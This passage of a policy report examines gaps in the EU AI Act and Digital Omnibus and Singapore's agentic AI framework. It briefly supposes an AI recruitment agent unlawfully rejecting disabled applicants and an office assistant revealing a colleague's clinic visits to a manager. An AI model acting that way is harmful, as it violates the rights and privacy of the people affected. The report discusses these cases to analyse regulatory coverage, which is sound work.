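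According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026), an amendment to the Act known as the Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems. These duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the list of sensitive uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Makers of the most capable general-purpose models already have a separate duty to report serious incidents, but that duty doesn't bind a company that only builds an office assistant on such a model.

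### Harms and changes that the Act misses

The Act covers some harms that cost the product's owner nothing. A recruitment agent that illegally rejects disabled applicants may satisfy the employer, but the breach of the applicants' rights would be a serious incident. The duty to report it doesn't depend on lost sales or a customer's complaint.

The office assistant probably falls outside these rules because its maker sells it for email and scheduling. High-risk uses include systems intended to monitor or evaluate workers' behaviour, and the manager's question about who has been least available comes close to that. But the category depends mainly on the system's intended purpose, not on each question a user asks. The maker would therefore decide whether to run the privacy tests that would reveal the answer about the colleague's clinic visits, although data-protection law could still apply to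 the disclosure.

Job losses fit the Act's definition of an incident even less. A lawful redundancy doesn't break any rule that protects fundamental rights or damage property. Employers must inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace, but they don't have to report how many jobs are lost afterwards.

Changes by tool suppliers are a harder case. Suppose a recruitment agent uses an outside service to look up applicants' qualifications, and the service starts to return their social media posts as well. If the agent now treats some groups unfairly, a change the provider didn't plan for has affected the agent's compliance. But the Act refers to a change to the AI system, and lawyers could argue about whether an outside service is part of that system. The provider's general duty to monitor performance is clearer because it applies whoever caused the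 change, but it helps only if the provider checks for the relevant harm.

The Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and its tool suppliers to have a written agreement covering the information and technical access that the provider needs in order to comply. The agreement could oblige a supplier to announce every new function. However, suppliers that publish their tools under a free and open-source licence are exempt, and that probably includes many people who run MCP servers.

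### Singapore's voluntary framework

In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority released voluntary guidance specifically for agents, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. It addresses any organisation that deploys agents, whether or not the use is high-risk, so it would cover the office assistant.

Under the framework, organisations should do four things. The first is to assess risks in advance and limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data. The second is to make people accountable and decide which steps need human approval. The third is to test agents before release, introduce them gradually and monitor them afterwards. The fourth is to give users the information and training to use agents responsibly.

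The framework includes the concern that staff may lose basic skills when agents take over the entry-level tasks that beginners learn from. This is close to the harm that the youth employment studies are trying to detect, but the framework treats it mostly as a training problem. An organisation could follow the advice by training its remaining staff well, without recording how many fewer beginners it hires.

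For tools, the framework suggests letting agents use only services on an approved list. This would block unknown servers, but an approved server could still change or move to another host under the same name, so the organisation would also have to repeat the approval whenever the hash of a tool's definition changes. Even then, the organisation would depend on the supplier to disclose changes that don't alter the definition, such as a new company gaining access to the data.
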